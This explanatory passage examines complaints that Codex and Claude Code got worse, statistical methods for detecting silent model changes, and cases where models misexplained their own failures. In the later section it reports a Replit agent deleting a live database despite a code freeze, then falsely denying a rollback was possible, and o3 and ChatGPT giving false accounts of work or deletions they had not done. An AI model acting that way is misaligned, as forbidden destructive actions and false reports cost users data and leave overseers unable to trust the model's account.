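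In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user named John Zachary Fitch says he found the cause. He says he reported the fault to OpenAI on January 8, 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and that OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. In his test, a calculation ran about 11 times faster without the fault, taking 0.239 seconds instead of 2.71. He says the fault made work on graphics cards 100 to 300 times slower.

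OpenAI's records support the core of this. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold, especially for programs that use graphics cards, and thanked Fitch for his investigation. According to the description of OpenAI's fix, the company had introduced the security measure as a precaution, without a known security problem to solve. The description also cites an issue numbered lower than Fitch's, so someone had probably reported the problem before him.

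According to a comment in the deleted code, the measure did not apply to debug builds, the versions programmers use while looking for errors. This may be one reason OpenAI's engineers overlooked the fault, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had moved its staff to the customers' setup in October. Fitch found that the fault appeared only on computers that located their libraries in particular ways, and OpenAI's evaluations may not have included any such computers.

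The evidence doesn't show that this fault explains the complaints of autumn 2025. Complaints had started around September 15, two weeks before the first affected version, and OpenAI didn't link them to the fault in its release notes or in the fix. In a later version of his account, Fitch writes that a specialised team at OpenAI investigated "for weeks" without finding a root cause. Tibo describes one working week of dedicated investigation that found several smaller causes. The tenfold slowdown in the pharmaceutical company's demonstration seems to match the fault, but a busy server or a model that reasons for longer would have looked the same to the people in the room.

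Codex could have helped here by running commands, but not by introspection. The model received only slow results and time-out messages, which might have come from badly written code. A command that printed the settings inside Codex would have shown that they were missing, while the same command in the user's own terminal showed them in place. Fitch's reproduction worked in much the same way.

### Three changes to Claude Code

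In March and April 2026, users complained about Claude Code. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a user who found it "so superficial and stupid I can't trust anything it does anymore", and reports speculation that Anthropic was trying to save money. Some of the users' evidence was Claude's own analysis of its session logs. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes but did not say what share of users each affected.

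Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Claude Code had been using high reasoning effort by default, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks. The company made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic knew from its tests that results would be slightly worse, but it had misjudged how much users would mind. It made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium, and on April 7 the company restored high effort as the default.

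The second change went wrong because of a bug. To save time and money, the service temporarily stores each conversation in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again with every request. After a period of inactivity, the conversation drops out of the cache, and the service has to process everything from the beginning on the next request. To make that request cheaper, Anthropic decided that Claude Code would remove older reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. From March 26, however, the program repeated the removal on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program removed even the reasoning from the current turn.

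Suppose Claude is repairing a payment program. In its reasoning, it considers changing how the program rounds amounts, but edits a different file because the change would break refunds. A test then passes. After the bug removes the reasoning from the conversation, Claude can still see the edit and the test result, but not why it left the rounding alone. A few turns later, it may decide that the rounding needs changing. Anthropic's users described this kind of behavior as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

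If a user then asked Claude why it chose the second file, it would have to infer a reason from the edit itself. A bug in the harness had created the conditions for confabulation. Anthropic believes the same bug also led to separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, because each removal changed the conversation and made the cached copy unusable.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's employees. It only appeared in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. Afterwards, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code it needed, and it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 read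 the program much as a human engineer would have, and Anthropic already knew which changes to show it.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on April 16, the prompt included an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

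A drop of that size is hard to detect, even for a company with plenty of computing power. If a model's success rate fell from a hypothetical 70 per cent to 67 per cent, a test that gave the two versions separate tasks would need about 3,750 tasks per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many tasks it contained. Users who noticed a severe decline in those four days may have been doing work that the instruction harmed more than average, or they may have been reacting to something else.

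### Why "was the model updated?" is too narrow

Anthropic says that none of the three changes affected its API or its inference layer, the systems that run the model. Mint reports that an Anthropic account on X said, "The models themselves didn't regress". A user who asked in April whether Anthropic had updated Opus 4.6 could have received an honest no, even though the product had become worse at the user's work.

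In the formula P(y | c, w, s), the weights w stayed the same. Lower effort changed the service s, while the deleted reasoning and the new instruction changed the context c. Anthropic's 2025 faults also changed s. The missing settings in Codex fall partly outside the formula because they slowed down other programs before the model received anything from them. A more useful question is what had changed in the text the model received, the way the service ran the model, or the tools the model relied on.

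These differences also determine how much a model could have helped diagnose the faults. The last column below is inferred from how each fault worked.

| Fault | When it was active | What the model had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 18, 2025 | Nothing about the server |
| Improbable tokens in Claude's answers | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | The stray words, without their cause |
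| Claude's most probable token lost | Late August to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | The words that replaced it |
| Repeated compaction in Codex | Growing in autumn 2025 | The latest summary |
| Codex switching languages | Found in October 2025 | The change of language |
| Codex subprocesses without their settings | October 1, 2025 to January 2026 | Slow commands, and a way to print the settings |
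| Lower default effort in Claude Code | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Nothing to show that the default had changed |
| Claude Code's earlier reasoning deleted | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Its actions, without the reasons |
| Length instruction in Claude Code | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | The full instruction |

The length instruction is the only cause that Claude could have quoted, but nothing in the context showed that the line was new or that it lowered results. The system prompt contained other instructions too, so Claude could only have guessed which one was responsible. Even Anthropic's engineers, who had written the prompt, had to run ablations to find out.

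### Shorter disclosures since then

OpenAI has confirmed further faults in Codex, usually in a few sentences. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes Sottiaux's posts from May 2026 about complaints that GPT-5.5 had got worse. On May 15 he said the team was investigating. The next day he said it had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline in Codex over roughly the previous 48 hours. Editor J found no formal post-mortem and no description of either issue. *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) also reports the episode and adds that OpenAI's status page recorded errors and slow responses in Codex on May 13, slightly before those 48 hours began.

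Users can't tell from so little detail whether the repair covers their complaint. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one person wrote that GPT-5.5 had been extraordinary in its first days but now behaved like version 5.3, and had failed a simple task after 15 or 16 requests. One of the two issues may have caused the decline if it began in mid-May, but they can't have been the whole cause if it began in April.

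In July 2026, Sottiaux gave a more specific explanation of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions mostly happened when people gave Codex full access to their computers without its protective restrictions. The model would try to make the variable for the user's home folder point to a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake. This time OpenAI attributed the immediate error to the model, but the damage also depended on the user's settings.

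OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Work that month. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that Sottiaux admitted some existing workflows with several agents had got worse. In September, users complained about OpenAI's Astra model. According to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), Sottiaux announced on September 12 that his team had worked with some affected users and confirmed and fixed several defects.

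### What outsiders can check

All these findings come from companies investigating their own products. The companies have the records and usually the best engineers for the job, but they also want to keep their customers. They are more likely to publish a long report when they have found something to fix, so the published cases can't show what proportion of complaints is justified.

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models, yet it had intentionally chosen a default setting that was slightly less intelligent in its own tests. The company said it chose the default because of speed and users' usage limits. Its statement is compatible with that choice only if "models" excludes the settings used to run them, a distinction few customers would make. The Decoder's article *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* linked the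 problems to an industry-wide shortage of computing power.

Outsiders can check parts of these accounts. Codex's command-line program has public source code, so Fitch could trace a fault to the change that introduced it, and anyone can read the fix. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates changes to Codex, such as the switch to GPT-5.2-Codex as the default model for many users on December 18, 2025. On February 17, 2026, OpenAI added a warning for users whose selected model has been downgraded. But many entries also contain the line "Additional performance improvements and bug fixes", which doesn't help someone trying to date a decline.

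Developers can test some of the causes themselves. While a Claude model remains available, they can send it the same tasks at medium and high effort, or with and without Anthropic's length instruction. They can compare a long Codex session that has gone through several compactions with a fresh one. The deletion of reasoning began with an instruction that Claude Code sent with each request, so a user who had recorded those requests in early April could look for the instruction.

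Outsiders can also check Anthropic's account by counting complaints by date. According to Anthropic's timeline, none of its three changes was active between the repair of April 10 and the new instruction of April 16, except for people who had not yet installed the repaired version. If users with the repaired version complained just as often during those days, Anthropic missed a cause or some of the complaints had nothing to do with the faults.

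A company's claim that its servers or weights did not change is much harder to verify. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's routing logs from August 2025 or recalculate the 0.8 per cent. If OpenAI's successive snapshots of GPT-5-Codex all went by the same name, outsiders can compare them only by using answers saved at the time.

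## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

People outside a company can't compare its old and new model weights, but they can often send both versions the same questions and count the answers. With a good count, they can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the prompt, chance, or a success that never happened. The best-known test, from 2023, gave an alarming result largely because of the questions the researchers chose.

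### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task they asked the models whether a number such as 17077 was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4 labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 numbers correctly in March but 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

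Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who write AI Snake Oil, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that could not recognise primes would have scored 100 per cent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4's March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

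Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. Their breakdown of GPT-4's answers gives these rates:

| Numbers that GPT-4 labelled correctly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The objection explains most of the June result, since a model that calls every number composite gets half of these questions right. It explains less of the March result, because a model that calls every number prime gets none of the composites right, and the March version got 70 per cent of them right.

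The two sets of composites weren't equally hard, however. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't find the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. The March version could have got most of its 70 per cent from the last digit alone, though nobody has shown that it did.

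The two teams also disagreed about the March version's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the logic mostly sound, with some mistakes in arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the models usually listed the possible divisors and then wrote that none worked, without doing any division. They admitted that the line between doing the check and pretending to do it is unclear.

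Both teams found that the June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, the length of "[No]".

### Behaviour and capability

AI Snake Oil distinguishes a model's behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt) from its capability (what it can do with some suitable prompt), based on how companies train models. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. Providers regularly adjust its behaviour afterwards with fine-tuning, a much cheaper kind of training. An update is therefore more likely to change when a model uses an ability than to remove it. This argument doesn't apply when a provider offers a smaller or compressed model under the same name.

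A tester needs only one prompt that works reliably to show that a model still has a capability. To show that the model has lost it, the tester has to try many reasonable prompts and fail with all of them, and even then someone may find one that works.

In the study's programming task, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as programs without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that the June version was adding extra text around its code, and AI Snake Oil pointed out that this made an answer fail the test even if the code was correct. But the extra text would still have broken software that ran the answers automatically.

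GPT-4 also improved at some tasks. Its score on questions that require combining several facts rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent.

In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) put prompt sensitivity first among the hard problems in evaluating language models. A tester who uses one prompt can't tell how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the wording. Repeating the prompt helps because the same prompt can produce different answers, but it doesn't show how much the wording affects the score.

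### Why identical requests get different answers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, most obviously because of sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that answers vary even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most probable token and the answer should stay the same.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the arithmetic. Willison quotes the post's main conclusion, that answers vary because the batch size changes with the load on the servers.

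These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that the company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, and got 80 different answers, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens.

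*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers. Reasoning models' answers varied most, because a small difference early in a long reasoning trace can lead to a different conclusion.

A different answer on a busy Friday afternoon is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, even at a temperature of zero, so a tester has to compare how often each kind of answer appears.

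### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

A tester can count correct answers to questions about prime numbers, but not to requests for essays or summaries. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that doesn't require grading the answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted version of the model and to the suspect service, and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

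The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It averages this count over pairs within the first pile, pairs within the second, and pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the piles is

distance = (average within first) + (average within second) − 2 × (average across).

If two answers from the same pile match in 12 positions on average, and answers from different piles also match in 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different piles match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, measure the distance again, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original.

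In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each and accepted a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The test's median detection rate was 77.4 per cent for models that put a hidden watermark in their text or ran at lower numerical precision, which saves money. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected every swap between different models except some within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three quarters.

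The team then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. Nine companies ran these endpoints in the summer of 2024, and all nine offered Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, chance would explain fewer than one of the eleven. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the team published its code and data so that others can check the result.

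Two endpoints can differ without one being worse than the other. On a programming task, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs were far apart even though both got fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks right, because they were wrong in different ways.

The weights of Claude and ChatGPT aren't published, so outsiders can't use them as the trusted version. They can use the same service's earlier answers instead, but only if somebody saved them. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, that typically needs only one answer per prompt from the service but about 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, so it can't be used on closed models.

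### Cheaper tests that run every day

Monitoring a service requires a test that is cheap enough to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token and the logarithms of the leading candidates' probabilities (log-probabilities). These numbers fluctuate from request to request, so the test compares their averages over many requests.

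The team compared the methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. It scored them by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing. Some copies differed from the original by a single training step, a far smaller change than swapping in a different model, so the comparison favours a very sensitive method.

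Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked some of the providers to confirm the changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

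A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without them by looking for prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely first token. At a temperature of zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, so a small change to the model has no visible effect. At a tie, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears.

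A single prompt of this kind would raise many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely and the tester draws three, all three will be the same a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½) even if the model has not changed. The researchers therefore averaged over five prompts. On the altered models, this gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for model equality testing on a similar budget.

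They then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers had stayed close to the original pattern for at least four days and then stayed away from it for as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model. The changelog may also help explain two others.

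All these tests hold the user's text fixed and detect a change in anything else that affects the answer, including a system prompt that the user can't see. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of a model's answers from different dates. Its test also detected instructions secretly inserted into the prompt.

### When only some requests go to another model

The tests are weaker if a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that uses 200 or 400 queries and is designed for services where the substitute answers 10 per cent of requests. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 10 per cent on the ordinary endpoints checked. That figure means little without the detection rate, because a test that never raised an alarm would also meet it.

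A 10 per cent substitution affects about 20 answers in 200 queries. The routing error on Anthropic's servers in August 2025 at first affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, or one or two in 200. If requests were misrouted independently, a test with 200 queries would have had a one in five chance of including no misrouted answer.

It is also hard to tell from a single answer which model wrote it. *IRIS*, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), includes a check for answers that don't resemble those of any model in its library. It flagged 19 per cent of answers from models outside the library, but also 4 per cent of answers from the model the service claimed to be using. If one request in ten went to a model outside the library, the share of flagged answers would rise only from 4 to 5.5 per cent. The method therefore relies on other statistics over many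 answers.

### Public trackers

Some websites test popular models every day and publish the results. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. In one day's results, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points for the tracker to count the difference as significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400 tasks.

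The length instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent and lasted four days. A tracker with these thresholds would probably have missed it, because detecting a drop of about 3 points takes more than a week of results.

Daily tests also produce false alarms. If a tracker uses the usual 5 per cent threshold and nothing changes for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰), assuming the days are independent. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* describes the same problem in machine-learning systems generally, where small false-positive rates add up until people tire of the alerts.

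The tracker takes its tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public problems as broken. A task that no model can pass lowers the score equally every day, so it doesn't create a false decline, but it doesn't help detect a real one either.

Another tracker, AI Stupid Level, looks for slow declines with the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up a model's shortfalls from its own average until the total crosses a threshold. Several slightly bad days can together trigger an alarm even if none would alone. The detector needs ten days of results before it can raise an alarm. The site also sends two fixed questions every hour to catch a sudden collapse.

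On November 8, 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* listed 75 active detectors for 25 models, and none had raised an alarm. On December 2, the site's *Claude Fable 5.1* page also showed no sustained decline, after about 70 days of results for that model. These results are fair evidence against a large and lasting drop on the site's own tasks. The site tests models through their public APIs, so its results aren't evidence about the apps. Anthropic says its three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 didn't affect its API, so such a tracker should have shown no decline while Claude Code's users were complaining.

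### Testing the bookkeeper's assistant

None of these trackers uses the bookkeeper's photographs, so she has to run her own test. She should begin with Monday's spreadsheet, because the assistant may never have read the picture. If the table has 30 amounts and all of them match the photograph to the cent, the assistant can't have guessed them, although a separate text-recognition tool in the app could have read the photograph instead of the model. If the categories are plausible but the amounts are wrong, the assistant made them up on Monday and there is no lost ability to explain.

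Next, she can resend Monday's saved prompt and photograph several times in new conversations, with memory turned off. If the assistant still refuses almost every time, Friday's wording and the earlier conversation aren't the cause, and she needs an older version for comparison.

This requires API access and a snapshot from before the change. She or a colleague can then send Monday's and Friday's prompts, with the same photograph, to both the old snapshot and the current version. Each of the four combinations needs repeated attempts. In the table, "works" means most attempts succeed.

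| Old snapshot, Monday's prompt | Old snapshot, Friday's prompt | Current version, Monday's prompt | Current version, Friday's prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | The new version |
| Works | Fails | Works | Fails | The new prompt |
| Works | Works | Works | Fails | The new version handles Friday's wording worse |
| Works | Works | Works | Works | The app, the earlier conversation or chance |
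| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | A tool in the app read Monday's picture, or the service has changed for both versions |

The third pattern is the reason for testing all four combinations. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023, when they gave both versions of GPT-4 the prime-number questions with and without the instruction to think step by step:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
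|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| With the instruction | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A tester would have reported a fall of 8.6 points between versions using only the plain question, or 32.9 points using only the longer prompt. The added instruction in the longer prompt raised the score by 24.4 points in March but by almost nothing in June. Most of the larger fall therefore came from a change in how the model responded to that instruction.

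For a fair comparison, both versions need the same system prompt, tools, temperature and reasoning effort. The tester should alternate between them so that a busy hour on the servers affects both. Gateways that offer models from many companies can switch providers automatically. *KBF* (2026), which tests 16 commercial endpoints, fixes the provider and turns off switching before it records a reference.

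The API also bypasses the app's instructions and software. If the current version reads the photograph every time through the API but the app keeps refusing, the fault is probably in the app.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose Monday's prompt works in 18 of 20 attempts on the old snapshot and in 12 of 20 on the current version. The success rates are 90 and 60 per cent, and chance could explain even a gap that large.

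Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be if the 30 successes and 10 failures were split at random into two groups of 20. A given group would get two failures or fewer about 3.2 per cent of the time. Either group could be the one with fewer failures, so the p-value is twice that, or about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. She has some evidence of a change, but she would see a gap this large about once in 15 tests of two identical versions.

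If the rates stay the same but there are 100 attempts in each set, with 90 successes in one and 60 in the other, the p-value is about 0.000001, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

The first result doesn't show that the versions are equally good, either. If the true success rates were 90 and 60 per cent, a test with 20 attempts on each side would give a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time. She should also decide on the number of attempts before starting, because adding attempts until the gap looks convincing would produce more false alarms than the threshold implies.

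Repeating one photograph tests the model only on that photograph, just as Rob Lynch's test covered only a single coding task. She therefore needs many different photographs, each tried on both versions. Five attempts on each of 20 photographs also provide less evidence than one attempt on each of 100, because one blurred picture can cause five failures.

### After the old snapshot is gone

Providers eventually retire their snapshots. AI Snake Oil complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept them for only a few months, which made research on its models hard to reproduce.

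Once the old snapshot is gone, nobody can fill in the first two columns of the bookkeeper's table. She can still check Monday's figures against the photograph and compare the two prompts on the current version. But she can't find out whether the old version would also have refused Friday's prompt, or how often it would have succeeded with Monday's. A single saved success doesn't establish that rate, because a version that succeeded only one time in ten could also have succeeded on Monday.

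A developer who saved several hundred old answers, with their exact prompts and settings, can still compare them with new ones using model equality testing. This can show that the service has changed on those prompts, but not whether the weights, the system prompt or the servers caused the difference. The developer also can't try a new prompt on the old version unless the model's weights were published. In that case, anyone with a copy can keep running the old version, though without the provider's own settings and software.

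## Reported cases of models explaining their own failures

Most people who see a model fail ask it what went wrong before they think of running a test. In a few public cases, people could later check the model's answer against a backup, a settings page or a company's statement. Several of these cases involve deleted data or a suspended account rather than a lost ability. But like the bookkeeper, the people who asked had a fluent explanation and no way of telling where it came from.

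### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing it and posting about his progress on X. The agent deleted his app's live database even though he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning it should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack.

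Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts that Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed what it had done wrong. It said it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when Lemkin asked it to rate the disaster, it gave a score of 95 out of 100. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin then reported that the rollback had worked, in posts that LatestLY reproduces.

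The agent's account contained at least four separate claims. The last column below is inferred.

| The agent's claim | What other evidence showed | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it | The record of its commands |
| It had broken the freeze | Masad acknowledged complaints about code freezes | The conversation, including Lemkin's question |
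| A rollback was impossible | The rollback worked | None that contained the answer |
| It had panicked | Nothing could confirm or refute it | Human accounts of accidents in its training text |

The false claim about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data he could still recover. The claim contradicted Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback reverses "any database changes", whether the user or the agent made them.

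According to Fortune, the agent said it had panicked in response to empty queries, meaning database requests that returned nothing. Someone with a log could check whether those queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not whether the agent panicked. Lemkin did not publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't check the queries.

Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, but the agent was wrong about whether anyone could get the data back. Lemkin overcorrected when he later told Fortune that the agent's claim to have deleted the database was wrong and that he should have challenged it.

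### Grok's suspension

On August 11, 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform. Gizmodo collected three of Grok's explanations. In one, Grok attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts", which it said xAI had removed. In another, which appeared in screenshots that Gizmodo could not verify, Grok attributed it to its own statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In the third, Grok denied being suspended and called the reports likely misinformation.

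The denial was false. The other two explanations are still unconfirmed. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that X gave no official reason. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He owned the platform and had an interest in playing down the political explanation, so his statement doesn't establish the cause. His remark about Grok's knowledge is easier to accept, because the suspension happened to an account on X, outside the model, and information about the reason could have reached Grok only through its training, its prompt or something it looked up.

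Grok gave an AFP reporter another explanation, in which a July update had "loosened my filters" to make it more engaging and less politically correct. By this account, the update led Grok to write bluntly about Gaza, which set off hate speech warnings. Some of this may have come from real news, since xAI had apologised in July for antisemitic comments by Grok, but nobody at X or xAI confirmed that an update led to the suspension. A user who received only this detailed answer would not have known from it that other users were getting different explanations.

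Gizmodo also reported that X itself described the reason as "inappropriate posts". AFP found no official explanation, and the phrase appears in Grok's reply. If Gizmodo took it from there, it reported a chatbot's guess as a company statement within days.

### Work that o3 never did

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce described tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT. In another it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user said the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error.

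The testers knew which tools the model had, so they could reject these claims without access to its reasoning. OpenAI discards reasoning between turns, so o3 couldn't look up how it had chosen the number. Transluce suggested that this might contribute to the problem. It would help to explain the story about copying, but not the original claim to have run a program, which o3 made when its work was still in the context. A better explanation for that claim is that the training text contains many posts by programmers who ran scripts on their own laptops.

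A comment on d_el_ez's *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't* (2025) gives a smaller example. Google's Gemini, asked to multiply 1,242,705,357 by 2,387,095,151, wrote that it was using "internal high-precision arithmetic" and gave 2,966,982,442,584,702,707. The correct product is 2,966,455,931,816,423,907. Gemini's answer is about 0.02 per cent too high, so it is a very good estimate but can't have come from the exact calculation Gemini described.

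### ChatGPT's cleared memory

The post describes how d_el_ez asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to delete its saved memories of them. The interface indicated that the model had called the memory tool, and ChatGPT said the memories were gone. When asked to list what it remembered, it listed nothing. After more prompting, it gave eleven examples of what ChatGPT might remember about somebody, and seven matched the user's saved memories. The settings page showed that ChatGPT had not deleted anything, and in a new conversation the model correctly said it had many memories.

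The settings page shows that the claim was false, but it is much less clear why ChatGPT made it. d_el_ez suspected scheming, with the model deliberately hiding information it judged too useful to lose, but described the evidence as less than foolproof. One commenter suggested that the deletion had failed without the model receiving any sign of it. Another pointed out that ChatGPT also draws on recent chats, through a separate setting, so clearing the saved list might leave other information behind.

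A third commenter offered an explanation that fits the odd list of examples. Once an assistant has said that it cleared its memory, the most likely continuation of the conversation is one in which it remembers nothing, even if the memories are still in the context. The model would have answered by treating its own earlier claim as fact, while the saved memories shaped its supposedly hypothetical examples. This explanation doesn't require an intent to deceive, though it doesn't rule one out. The record of the tool call might have shown whether the deletion failed, but it never became public.

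When d_el_ez tried again with access to past chats turned off, ChatGPT claimed to have no memories but mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech", which was close to the truth. After d_el_ez switched the memory feature off and on, ChatGPT behaved as if it had none. The earlier behaviour could have been caused by a delay or a caching fault in the product, although d_el_ez found it hard to reproduce cleanly.

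### False denials of ability

The agent's claim about Replit's rollback falsely denied something the product could do. ChatGPT denied an ability of its own as early as November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released it. While helping a user who wanted a recipe for a beetroot drink, it recommended orange juice as a substitute for tequila because the two were similarly acidic. When the user asked a few messages later how their pH compared, ChatGPT replied that it had no access to information about the pH of substances and could not browse the internet.

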